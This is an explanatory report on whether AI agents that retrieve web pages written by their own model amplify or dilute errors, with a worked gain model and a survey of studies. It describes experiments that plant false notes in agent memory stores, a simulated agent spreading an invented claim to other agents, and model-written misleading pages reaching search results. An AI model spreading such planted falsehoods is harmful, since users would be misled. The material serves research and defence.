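# Do AI Agents That Read Their Own Model's Writing Fail Together? Self-Reinforcing Errors or Self-Limiting Noise

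## What a same-model retrieval loop is, and what would make it serious

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its predictions. The weights then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. An AI agent is a language model with tools, so it can run a web search, open a page, edit a file or send a message, and it can work through a task in many steps. Many copies of one model can run at the same time, all with the same weights.

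A same-model retrieval loop arises when agents or their users post a model's text online, a search engine indexes it, and other copies of the model find it and use it in new text, some of which also goes online. If the original text contains a mistake, one view is that each round entrenches it until many agents fail in the same way. The other view is that search ranking, human-written pages, varied questions and random variation keep such mistakes few and scattered.

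### How an agent answers from the web

The standard name for answering from fetched documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who built a system with two stores of knowledge. One was the weights of a text generator with 400 million parameters, which they called parametric memory. The other, the non-parametric memory, was an index of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. Given a question, a retriever picked out the handful of passages that matched best, and the generator wrote an answer from the question and those passages. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer was roughly

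p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(page | question) × p(answer | question, page)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. The weights fix how the generator responds to a given page, and the index fixes which pages there are to respond to.

Lewis and colleagues then changed the index without changing the generator. They asked the system who held each of 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Changing the documents alone can therefore change a model's answers, and a retrieval loop depends on this. The system could also answer from the generator's memory. On one set of questions, it was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

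Present-day agents have more freedom than this. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its search tool can run a search, open a page, and look for text within a page. A reasoning model can refine its searches as it reads the results. The answer comes with citations, but the model often consults more pages than it cites. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude typically runs one to three searches to find a single fact and ten or more to compare several things.

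### One false claim, once round

Tabulon is an imaginary software library that stores records in files. Version 5 misreads the dates in files that version 4 wrote, and the maintainers mention this in one line of a long changelog. A developer asks an agent whether version 5 can open her old files. The agent finds the project's home page and an old tutorial, misses the changelog, and answers yes.

The loop requires the agent to search the web. According to Anthropic, Claude answers directly when a request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts or coding concepts, and searches when the answer may have changed or lies outside its training data. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends web search for subjects on which a model's knowledge is limited, such as niche programming interfaces and specific configuration values. A compatibility question about a small library is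 that kind of subject. An agent that skips the search avoids the loop but may still make the mistake, because if the weights already incline the model towards "yes", it will answer yes from memory.

The wrong answer can spread only if it leaves the developer's private chat. She may open an old file, see nonsense in the date column and never repeat the claim. But suppose she asks the agent to draft an upgrade guide, the draft repeats the claim in its second paragraph, and she posts it on her blog.

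The post then has to get into a search engine. Google's works in three stages: crawling, in which automated programs download pages; indexing, in which Google analyses the pages and stores them in a database; and serving, in which it returns results for a query. Google doesn't guarantee that it will crawl, index or serve any page, even one that follows its published guidelines, and some pages drop out at each stage.

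Next, another copy of the model has to find the post. A second user is planning the same upgrade, and the agent writes a query. The changelog may rank first if the query mentions date errors, while the blog post may rank first if it asks for an upgrade guide. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates three quantities. The pool share is the fraction of model-written pages among all the pages available, the exposure share is the fraction among the top ten results, and the citation share is the fraction among the pages that the answer cites. A false page can stay in the pool for years without ever reaching the top ten or being cited.

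Retrieving a post doesn't guarantee that the model reads it, either. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write a short program that filters the search results, so that only what looks relevant reaches the model's context, the text it has available when it answers. If the filter drops the post, the model won't read the claim in it.

Then the model may read the claim and not follow it. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied this conflict in ATLAS, an earlier retrieval-augmented model, by adding a false answer ("Milan", in their example) to the text it read. The model sometimes copied from the text and sometimes answered from memory with high confidence. This shows that a model can ignore a claim it reads, but not how often current agents do so, and memory only helps if it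 is right. For this particular claim, an agent with access to a computer can do better by opening a version 4 file and looking at the dates, but many claims on the web can't be checked that easily.

If the second agent accepts the claim and its user publishes migration notes, two pages now contain the error. A third agent then finds two sources that agree, and unless the notes cite the blog post, it can't tell from either page that one came from the other. Whether the claim spreads or dies out depends on how many new false pages each false page leads to on average, after accounting for all these ways the claim can drop out.

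### Why this is not model collapse

The better-known worry about models consuming their own output concerns training. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which one generation of models produces data that pollutes the next generation's training set. Rare cases disappear first, and later generations converge on a narrow range of outputs that may look little like the original data.

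In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) explain the mechanism with a die. Ten rolls of a fair die will include no 2 about one time in six. If you then reweight the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Every round of sampling and refitting can lose something in this way, and only fresh data can bring it back. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small language model on its predecessor's output, it got worse on real text, though mixing in a random 10% of the original data each time kept the loss minor.

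In the formula above, model collapse changes the weights, while a same-model retrieval loop changes only the pages. The retrieval loop is therefore faster, since a false page can affect an answer as soon as an index lists it, with no new model needed. It may also make the narrowing sharper because, as Druck and Smith point out, an answer from search rests on a small number of documents, whereas training draws on a large part of the internet. But it should be easier to repair. Shumailov and colleagues call the defects of model collapse irreversible, whereas correcting the false Tabulon pages would change the next answer that relied on them, judging by the index swap of Lewis and colleagues, provided that somebody finds all the copies.

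The processes can also combine. Pages that stay online may end up in a later model's training data, and that model could then repeat the claim about Tabulon from its weights, without retrieving the pages.

The literature uses two similar terms for different things. Yu and colleagues use "retrieval collapse" to mean that model-written pages first crowd other sources out of the search results and then let low-quality or hostile material through. Druck and Smith use "RAG collapse" to mean that repeated answers to one question converge on the same content, though "response collapse" is a clearer name for this. Neither paper's term implies that the answers are false.

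### Whose words and whose answer

A model-written page is any page that a language model wrote. Druck and Smith reserve the term "self-authored" for a page that a model generated from its own answer to a question and that the same model later retrieves. The blog post about Tabulon is self-authored if the agent that reads it runs on the same model as the agent that drafted it, but only model-written if the reader is a different company's model.

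The distinction matters because a model might agree more readily with its own pages, since it would have given the same answer, or might favour their style. Text from another model has less of either advantage, although two models can make the same mistake. So a count of model-written pages on the web is only an upper limit on the number of self-authored pages that any one model could encounter.

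A person can also write a page in her own words but take its answer from the model. Suppose the developer had asked the agent for advice and then typed it out in her own style. The page would be human-written and would pass software that detects AI text, but it would still contain the model's mistake. Druck and Smith give the example of a writer who gets a list of the best movies from ChatGPT and then writes the article. Such a page falls outside their definition, but if it repeats a false claim from the model, it belongs in the loop because the claim is harmful no matter who typed it.

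In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the same model, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, wrote the artificial pages and later answered questions from them. But it wrote the pages by merging documents that Google had returned, so most of the content came from elsewhere, even though the wording was the model's. The results are therefore much more informative about model-written pages in search than about a model that reads back its own opinions.

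### Three levels of harm

"The loop is harmful" can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in severity and in the evidence needed to show them.

| Harm | In the Tabulon case | What a study has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers grow alike | Every copy gives the same reply about old files, right or wrong | How much repeated answers differ from round to round |
| A false claim persists | Copies go on answering "yes" although the changelog has the true answer | Whether answers are true from round to round, with correct pages also on offer |
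| Many agents act wrongly together | Hundreds of agents upgrade in the same week and overwrite the dates in customers' records | What the agents do, how many of them do it, and when |

Alike is not the same as wrong. The example in Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* is the winner of the 2024 Super Bowl: everyone who asks wants the same correct answer, and variety would be a fault. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they gave a search system 1,000 questions with known answers and added model-written pages until these made up two-thirds of the pool. About four-fifths of the retrieved pages were then model-written, and the answers were still right about 68 to 70% of the time, as they had been at the start. (The added pages were also correct more often than the web pages they drew on, 67% against 52%, so this was a gentle test.)

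Even in the training loop, a model's output can become more correct while losing variety. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained small models on logical expressions that all evaluated to "true", then trained each new generation only on the output of the last. The first generation got noticeably more expressions wrong than its training data had. By the sixth, every expression was true, but by the thirty-ninth the model had lost all variety. Both properties are worth measuring, because a model that only repeats one true statement would still score perfectly on correctness.

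This limits what the main simulation of the loop can show. Druck and Smith report that most of their runs ended with every answer saying the same thing. But they deliberately left out factual questions, reasoning that answers to those already agree, and used questions such as which restaurants are best. They measured how similar the answers were, not whether they were true. Their result is evidence that answers grow alike, though Axios raises the caveat that their firm advises companies on visibility in AI search. The simulation doesn't show whether the Tabulon claim would survive a changelog that contradicts it.

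A false guide could stay online for a decade and mislead three people a year without causing a joint failure. For many agents to fail together, they have to face the same question at about the same time, find the same false claim, act on it without testing it, and do something that is hard to undo. Software releases can meet the timing condition because many users upgrade within the same few weeks. The other conditions depend on how people deploy the agents, so experiments on search results alone can't establish them.

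Agents can also fail together without a loop. Copies of one model share their weights, so if those weights incline the model to think that version 5 reads old files, hundreds of agents may corrupt the dates without having read anything on the subject. Showing that the loop caused a failure requires running the same agents on the same task with and without the model's own pages in the search results.

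## The case for self-limiting noise and the case for self-reinforcement

People who doubt that the loop matters would expect such a comparison to show little difference, and people who worry about it would expect a large one. Both sides accept that models make mistakes and that some end up online. They disagree about how likely one wrong page is to lead to another.

### The case that errors stay small

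A wrong page does lasting harm only if it leads to another wrong page or a wrong action. To do that, it must rank well, remain credible beside the better pages around it, and convince an agent that may already know the right answer. If each of these steps stops a good part of the errors, a wrong page leads on average to fewer than one new wrong page, and the chain of copies soon ends. Meanwhile, people keep publishing pages written without the model, so the remaining false pages become a smaller share of what there is to read.

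The argument depends most on ranking. In the Tabulon example, there are good reasons for a search engine to rank the project's own changelog above a week-old blog post, and the changelog remains available after the post appears. Some experimental evidence supports this idea. When Yu and colleagues filled two-thirds of a pool with deliberately misleading pages, a ranker built on a language model kept nearly all of them out of the top ten, though a simpler keyword-based ranker did much worse.

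Users also ask different questions. One asks whether version 5 opens old files, another asks how to speed up a large import, and a third pastes in an error message. A page that is wrong about dates will probably reach only the first.

Random errors also scatter. Suppose a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over five different claims. A hundred pages written from those answers would include ninety that agree on the truth and two for each false claim, so an agent that compared several pages would nearly always see a false claim contradicted. But this works only if the errors are random. If the weights bias every copy towards the same false claim, all hundred pages will repeat it. Scattering also helps less with a yes-or-no question like the one about old Tabulon files, because there is only one wrong answer and all ten wrong pages would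 give it.

An agent that does see conflicting pages may choose well between them. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reported "no significant self-preference effect in RAG frameworks". The two models tested, both from 2023, tended to follow the factually correct passage even on questions they couldn't answer from memory. But one of them, LLaMA, still rated its own passages above human-written ones on a five-point scale, by 0.56 points on one question set and 0.23 on the other.

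Finally, a loop can spread correct answers as easily as false ones. Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI*, simulated a new topic with nothing yet written about it. Three answers compete: two good ones, with quality scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and a bad one with 0.1. All three are equally common at the source. Whenever somebody takes an answer from a search engine or an AI system and reuses it online, the answer gets through with probability

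(q + C) / Σ (q + C)

where q is the quality of that answer, the sum runs over all three answers, and C stands for how little attention people pay to quality. With C at 0.1, the best answer gets through three times as often as the bad one. The advantage compounds, because each reused answer makes the next reuse of the same answer more likely. In a scenario where people reused ten answers from ordinary search for every one from AI, and chose with that much care, the share of bad answers among the reused ones ended up lower than in a world without AI. Garetto and colleagues chose these parameters and didn't measure them, so the result shows only that a loop can improve what is online under plausible conditions.

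### The parallel with retraining

The most developed argument for the reassuring view comes from research on training. In the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues, each model's output replaced the data that its predecessor had learned from. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what would happen if the generated text joined the original data instead. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The next model then trained either on the new collection alone or on everything so far. With replacement, the error on held-out stories rose round after round. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment says more about keeping the original data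 than about keeping human data.)

Linear regression, which fits a line to noisy points, shows why. Each fit learns from data that the previous fit generated, so it inherits the earlier error and adds some noise of its own. If the new batch is all the data there is, every round adds the same amount, and the squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If instead the batch joins i − 1 earlier ones, it makes up only 1/i of the data. Its noise then enters with weight 1/i, and the squared error that it adds shrinks as 1/i². The total is

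1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.65 times the first round's error, however many rounds follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a training set that grows at the same pace but consists entirely of the latest model's output. Its terms are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and that sum has no upper limit, though it grows slowly. A bigger pile isn't enough, therefore: the early data has to stay in it. Even then some detail can go. When they ran the accumulating version with a generator of face images, the error still crept up and the faces lost features such as glasses.

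Later papers disagree about how reassuring this is, partly because they disagree about what collapse means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. They describe an image model whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who trained it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions are overstated, because many assume that developers delete all the old data each round. But they also warn of "very real threats to tails of the data distribution", meaning the loss of rare cases. The changelog entry about Tabulon's dates is such a case.

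The less reassuring papers use a stricter standard than whether the error stops growing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data, so a bounded error can still qualify. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is much milder than getting worse every round, and it can be true even if the error stops growing.

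For retrieval, the parallel holds for the pool of pages but is weaker for what an agent reads from it. The web does accumulate pages, since a false blog post doesn't remove the changelog. But training uses the whole pool, whereas an agent reads only a few top-ranked pages. In the gentle test by Yu and colleagues, all the original web pages stayed in the pool, yet model-written pages still took about four-fifths of the top results. An agent that reads only those results would miss most of the originals, much as if they had been deleted. Ranking therefore determines whether an accumulating pool affects its readers as if new pages had replaced the old ones.

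Reading a few pages also leaves more to luck. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues (a different group from Chen, Jin and colleagues) gave an agent a store of ten notes about an invented company, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the agent drew eight notes at random, answered a question from them and added its answer to the store. Of 220 runs, 39 ended with the store mostly clean, 173 with it mostly false and only eight in between, so the average described almost none of them. Their explanation is that retraining averages over a whole corpus, which evens out the luck, while an agent reading eight notes at a time doesn't have that benefit.

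That experiment is a hard test of the reassuring view, because the store contained only the agent's own notes and the ones the researchers planted, and there was no changelog to find. It also suggests how much ranking matters. When Chen and colleagues started with one false note in ten, ranking the notes by similarity to the question instead of drawing them at random cut the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points. With nine false notes in ten, the same change made the results slightly worse.

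### The case that errors build up

The case for self-reinforcement is that copies of one model share the same weights and therefore the same inclinations, so a mistake made by one copy may be made by most of them. Their errors would then concentrate on one claim, whereas random errors would scatter. Pages containing the claim take almost no effort to produce, and they match the questions people ask because a model wrote them to answer those questions. Another copy finds such a page, agrees with it, and helps someone write another. Druck and Smith make the strongest claim, that "even a single self-authored reference can trigger collapse", though by collapse they mean that answers become alike, whether right or wrong.

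Model-written pages can match a question closely, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on ranking. A reader who wants to know whether old files will open can find the answer at the top of a model-written upgrade guide, but has to search for it in a changelog that lists every change. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score pages from 1 to 5. Pages that a related model had written from its own answers beat the original pages by 1.23 points on how directly they answered and by 0.78 on relevance, and tied with them on accuracy. A search engine that ranks pages by how well they fit the query could therefore favour such pages even though they are no more accurate. However, because GPT-5.2 is closely related to the model that wrote the pages, its scores may reflect a bias towards that model's style.

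The reassuring argument relies partly on people checking answers before they post them, and they may not. Garetto and colleagues warn of "intellectual laziness" among people who take fluent answers on trust. They cite a study of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information, and users overlooked it 39% of the time. Those answers came from earlier models, so the error rate today is probably lower, but people may still overlook errors as often. Garetto and colleagues also simulated a future in which people reuse ten answers from AI for every one from search, and raised C from 0.1 to 1 for the AI answers. At that value, the best answer gets through only 1.4 times as often as the bad one. The share of bad answers was about ten times as high as in the other scenarios.

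Even so, good answers still won on average, and the share of bad ones fell over time to a fairly low level. The danger was greatest in the first weeks, when few answers existed and a bad one could take the lead by chance. Garetto and colleagues found that this was less likely when the system declined to answer until it had more information, but more questions then went unanswered. In all these scenarios a person decides what to reuse. An agent that publishes by itself removes even that careless check, and Yu and colleagues expect that defences will then have to track agents' behaviour as well as the text they produce.

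In a loop, agreement between pages can mislead the reader instead of protecting them, as when the migration notes on Tabulon took their claim from the blog post. Chen and colleagues tried to protect a store of notes by admitting a new note only if it agreed with those already there. Once most of the store was false, this rule kept out corrections, and every model's store ended about 99% false. Labels showing where each note came from made no difference unless they happened to correlate with whether the note was true.

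They also tested whether varied errors cancel out by planting three different falsehoods instead of one, but the variety gave no protection. The falsehood the agent copied first spread while the others became rarer, and the model's chance of repeating something false depended on how many of the retrieved notes were false, whether or not those notes agreed. This is evidence against the scattering argument, although the calculation with ninety correct pages assumes a pool that starts out mostly correct, and theirs didn't.

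Prior knowledge helped only partly. In a version with real facts, when every note the agent retrieved was false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

Human writers are the remaining source of new, independent text, but some of them take their answers from the model, like the developer who types out the agent's advice in her own style. Druck and Smith call this a form of knowledge collapse, a term they credit to Peterson (2025). *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) defines the term as a continuous narrowing of ideas. If many writers work like this, the web can keep gaining human-written pages but little new information. The accumulation result would then be much less reassuring, because the human share of the pool would no longer measure how much of the pool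 is independent of the model.

Druck and Smith concede that something similar happens without AI, when writers all read the same sources or rely on Google's top results, but argue that AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce. A better reason for hope is that writers can correct what they read. Garetto and colleagues modelled people who blend two search results into a new page. When the writers always recognised the better source, the share of bad answers ended lower than without blending, and when they mixed sources indiscriminately, it ended markedly higher. Whether human writers dilute a model's errors or pass them on depends on how often they check its output, which none of these papers measures.

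### Who makes each case

Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the firm that advises on visibility in AI search. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, the version of the study on the company's site, explains that many of the questions came from the firm's prompt-tracking tool and that questions comparing products or places are "the types of prompts that marketers target". Graphite would benefit if companies believed that early mentions in AI answers become permanent, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Druck and Smith have made one easier by publishing their raw data, and they say that they "do not definitively prove that RAG collapse is already happening".

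Yu and colleagues work for Naver, a South Korean search company. They recommend ranking that weighs accuracy and origin as well as relevance, which their employer could sell. But their results support both sides, since they found that model-written pages crowd the top results and that a good ranker keeps the misleading ones out.

The accumulation research, which supports the reassuring view, comes mostly from universities, with one co-author at Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that invests in AI companies. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote both this research and the position paper, so the position paper isn't an independent check on the result. These researchers don't claim anything about search. Others extend their result to live retrieval, and the companies selling AI search have the most to gain from that extension. Garetto and colleagues, whose model partly supports each side,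 work at universities and a public research council and have no obvious commercial stake.

### The steps in dispute

The case for self-limiting noise needs less evidence than the case for self-reinforcement. Errors on a given question can reinforce themselves only if every filter fails at the same time, whereas one very effective filter is enough to stop them, because a false page that never reaches the search results can't mislead anyone. It is hard to imagine every filter failing for a question like the boiling point of water, which thousands of good pages answer, but much easier for a question with few reliable pages (a data void). Both sides could therefore be right about different questions, so we need to know which questions the evidence on each step covers.

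| Step | If errors limit themselves | If errors reinforce themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model answer a question | Wrong answers differ from one copy to the next | Most copies give the same wrong answer |
| Somebody publishes the answer | People catch many errors before posting | Agents and hurried users post them unchecked |
| A search engine ranks the page | It falls below established human pages | It ranks level with them or higher, because it fits the query |
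| Other agents search | Their questions vary, and few of them meet the page | Many ask nearly the same thing and get the same few pages |
| An agent reads pages that conflict | It follows the accurate page, whoever wrote it | It leans towards the page that its own model wrote |
| An agent finds pages that agree | They are independent, so agreement is a sign of truth | They copy one another, and agreement hides the error |
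| People publish new pages | New information dilutes the false claim | Many of the pages repeat the model's answer in human words |
| The cycle repeats | The false share of pages stays small or shrinks | A few early pages decide whether a topic ends up mostly right or mostly wrong |

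## When a loop dies out and when it grows: a worked model

The effects of these steps multiply, so modest differences at each one can determine whether a loop stays harmless or takes over a topic. The small calculation below is this report's own illustration. Nobody has measured its inputs for a real question, so the results show only how such a loop can behave.

### The calculation

Take one question, say whether Tabulon 5 opens version 4 files, and let x be the share of pages on it that give one particular wrong answer. Ranking may put those pages in front of an agent more or less often than their number suggests, so let a be their ranking advantage. With a = 2, a wrong page is twice as likely to reach the agent as a right one. The exposure e, which is the wrong pages' share of what the agent retrieves, is then

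e = a·x / (1 + (a − 1)·x)

In the denominator, each wrong page counts a times and each right page counts once. If a = 2 and 10% of the pages are wrong, about 18% of the retrieved pages are wrong.

The agent answers wrongly with probability b + s·e. Here b is its error rate when no retrieved page contains the error, which covers mistakes that come from the weights or from misreading a good page. The effect of reading wrong pages is s, so the error rate is b + s when all the retrieved pages contain the error.

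Some of these answers go online. Let m be the share of new pages that repeat the model's answer, whether an agent posts the text or a person retypes it in her own words. All other writers, by assumption, never make this error. The share of wrong pages settles where new pages contain the error exactly as often as existing ones:

x = m·(b + s·e)

While wrong pages are rare, e is close to a·x, so each wrong page leads on average to m·a·s new ones. This product is the loop gain. With a gain of 0.5, a batch of new errors leads to a round of copies half its size, then one a quarter its size, and the total levels off at twice the original batch. With a gain above one, each round is larger than the last, and growth slows only when wrong pages are common enough to displace one another in the results.

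Neither m nor s can exceed one, so the gain can exceed one only if a does. Even perfect copying doesn't make a rare error take over unless something favours the wrong pages over the right ones.

### Four cases

All four cases use a = 2. The "no loop" column gives m·b, the share of pages that would be wrong if agents never read each other's mistakes.

| Case | m | s | b | Gain | Wrong pages, no loop | Wrong pages, with loop | Agent's error rate, with loop |
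|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare error, moderate loop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Common error, moderate loop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Rare error, strong loop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.62 | 0.9% | 64% | 71% |
| The same, with reliable pages in half the slots | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.9% | 4% | 4.5% |

The first two cases have the same gain, and the loop is bounded in both. In the first, it doubles the agent's error rate from 1% to 2%, which few users would notice. In the second, it raises the rate from 30% to 50%. That is a smaller relative increase, but an extra 20 answers in every 100 are now wrong. So a loop with a gain below one can still do harm if the copies already share the mistake.

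In the third case, the agent errs once in a hundred tries when it reads only good pages, but ends up wrong about seven times in ten. Even if this starting rate, b, were one in a million, the share of wrong pages would still settle at about 62%, because once the error starts to spread, the final share depends mostly on the gain.

The fourth case changes only the search results, so that reliable pages always fill half of the slots. This halves e, which lowers the gain from 1.62 to 0.81 and the share of wrong pages from 64% to 4%. This is the strongest point in favour of the reassuring view, because the search engine doesn't have to keep out every bad page. But it does have to identify reliable pages, and in a data void there may be none.

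The third case is also less plausible than it looks. The ranking advantage could belong to model-written pages in general, perhaps because they answer the question directly, and then it would help right pages as much as wrong ones. If nine pages in ten repeat the model's answer, most of the right pages have the same advantage, and it nearly cancels out. If all model-written pages have an advantage of 2 over the rest and the other numbers stay the same, the gain is about 0.85 and about 6% of pages are wrong. However large this shared advantage is, the gain never reaches one. A runaway loop therefore needs an advantage that is specific to the wrong answer. A clear but wrong "yes" in an upgrade guide might have one over a true answer in line 214 of a changelog, and so might a page that agrees with what the model already tends to say.

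The third case does not happen quickly. Suppose the topic starts with ten correct pages and no page goes offline. The web would need about 355 pages on the topic before the wrong share reached 10%, and more than 6,000 before it reached 32%, half its final level. Few niche questions will ever attract that many. If new pages replace old ones, the loop moves faster. With an average page lifetime of 100 days, which Garetto and colleagues assume in their simulations, the wrong share would reach 10% in about a year and 32% in about 21 months. By then the developer may have replaced the model, which would also change b.

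### What the calculation leaves out

The model's most obvious omission is corrections. We can add them by making wrong pages disappear sooner than right ones. If wrong pages last half as long, the gain halves, which gives the third case a gain of 0.81, the same as reserving half the slots. Publishing a rebuttal is a weaker remedy if the wrong pages stay up. The best test is the simulated web that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built for *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (not the Yu whose team filled search results with model-written pages). One agent promoted an invented claim to five others, who could search, exchange messages, remember, and publish articles supporting whatever they accepted. When the promoter stopped halfway through, the share of agents who accepted the claim changed by less than one percentage point. Rebuttal articles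 on the simulated web cut acceptance from 84.4% to 57.1%, and a correction sent directly to every agent cut it to 27.8%.

The calculation also leaves out chance. It always settles at one value, whereas Chen and colleagues' stores of notes ended up mostly clean or mostly false from the same start. Even with a gain of 1.62, a chain of errors that starts from a single wrong page can die out by chance. This happens about a third of the time if all pages last equally long and copies arise independently. Chance can also help an error spread early on, so Garetto and colleagues ran 30,000 simulations of a topic's first 120 days instead of relying on equations for the average.

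Real retrieval may change more abruptly than the exposure formula, which is smooth. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) studies search systems that represent each text as a point in space and return the points nearest to the query. In its synthetic test, the system returned 20 documents. The chance of finding the one that answered an unusual query stayed near one until the number of other documents around it passed a critical value, then fell abruptly to near zero. The changelog could disappear from the results in the same way, after a long period in which extra guides seemed harmless. The test used only two dimensions; adding more delayed the drop without preventing it.

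A page can also report a claim without taking a position on it, as in "some users say old files open fine." Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had four language models write short articles about twelve disputed facts over five rounds, from packets in which false accounts outnumbered true ones three to one. In one arm, two of the twelve items in each packet were the writers' own earlier articles, and in the other, outside material took their place. By the last round, the returning articles had raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points and lowered the share endorsing it by 8.33. Whether the loop made things worse therefore depends on whether a page counts as wrong for containing the false claim or only for endorsing it.

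The calculation covers only one question and one model. Gain will differ between questions, so a few can have a gain well above one even when the average is below one. Other companies' models might make different mistakes, which would dilute this one, or the same mistake, in which case m should include their pages too.

### Which measurements would supply the numbers

A researcher could find b by removing every page containing the error from the search results and asking many copies of the agent the same question. She could then find s by putting wrong pages back in known proportions and asking again. Yu, Wang and colleagues come close to measuring both. With nothing to read, their ten models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the invented claims. After ten rounds on the simulated web, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Claude Opus 5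 went from 0.6% to about 40% on average, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, went from 0% to about 95%.

These figures probably overstate s for an ordinary mistake, because one agent was promoting the claim, the agents reading it also drew on other agents' messages and their own memory, and no background page mentioned the invented item, so nothing contradicted it. The figures are reasonable for a data void under attack. We can't infer much about m from them, because the promoter's pages and messages were enough to keep acceptance high even when the persuaded agents published nothing.

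Measuring a means comparing wrong pages' share of the pool with their share of the results. Yu and colleagues at Naver made this comparison for their generated pages, which made up two-thirds of the pool but four-fifths of the results, implying an advantage of about 2. But that advantage is for model-written pages, not wrong ones, and this distinction determines whether the gain can exceed one.

The quantity m is the hardest to measure because it depends on where an answer came from, not who wrote the words. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) combines several AI detectors and treats each as an imperfect measure, but it counts all text that a language model generated or revised, including pages where a model only tidied a person's correct answer. It also finds that about four-fifths of the growth in such text is on peripheral domains, which have few links to well-connected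 sites. If those domains rank poorly in search results, a web-wide figure will overstate the share of such text in the pages agents are likely to read.

Liu's design compares the same writers with and without their own earlier articles, keeping everything else equal. This measures the loop's contribution directly, without estimating each number separately. Nobody has yet done this on the live web.

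### How published models compare

The closest published model to this one is by Garetto and colleagues. It tracks copies of each answer through five stores: outside sources, the web, a training set, a search engine and a language model. Their AI-heavy scenario also includes one fresh answer a day for every ten reused from search and 100 from AI, before any quality filter. AI's share of new pages is therefore about 90%, the same as m in the third case, but bad answers lose out in their scenario and take over in the third case. The outcomes differ because every filter in their model favours better answers at least slightly. This amounts to an a below one for the bad answer, which keeps the gain below one. Garetto and colleagues say that fitting their parameters to data "makes little sense", because companies keep crawling rates secret and habits change within months, so they use the model only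 to compare scenarios.

In several other models, reuse by itself is also neutral. Riis (2026) proves this in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* for simple text generators that learn from a shared body of text and add to it. The expected frequency of a rare form stays the same from one round to the next, which corresponds to a gain of exactly one. Rare forms still disappear by chance, as the 2 did from the reweighted die. Any further change depends on what publishing and ranking favor.

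*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulates something near this neutral case. Three language models draw at random from a shared pool and add their answers to it, so a = 1. Nobody adds human text, and after 60 rounds nine-tenths of the pool is machine-written. The answers become more alike, but they are opinions about the future of Bitcoin, so there is no error to track. Druck and Smith's simulations also add no new human pages, so both sets of experiments in effect fix m at 1, the setting most favourable to a loop.

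Economists have reached a similar threshold for a slower loop, in which AI systems retrain on what people say and people listen to the AI. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, show that distortions fade only if a single amplification factor is below one. Without any filtering by regulators, their equations imply the condition

(1 − δ)·(μ + (1 − μ)·α) < 1

where δ is the part of a distortion that checking or forgetting removes, μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and α is how strongly people amplify what they pass on. If they pass things on without amplifying them (α = 1), the left side is 1 − δ, and distortions always fade. As with ranking, the danger comes from whatever amplifies the claim. How quickly the AI retrains doesn't appear in the condition at all.

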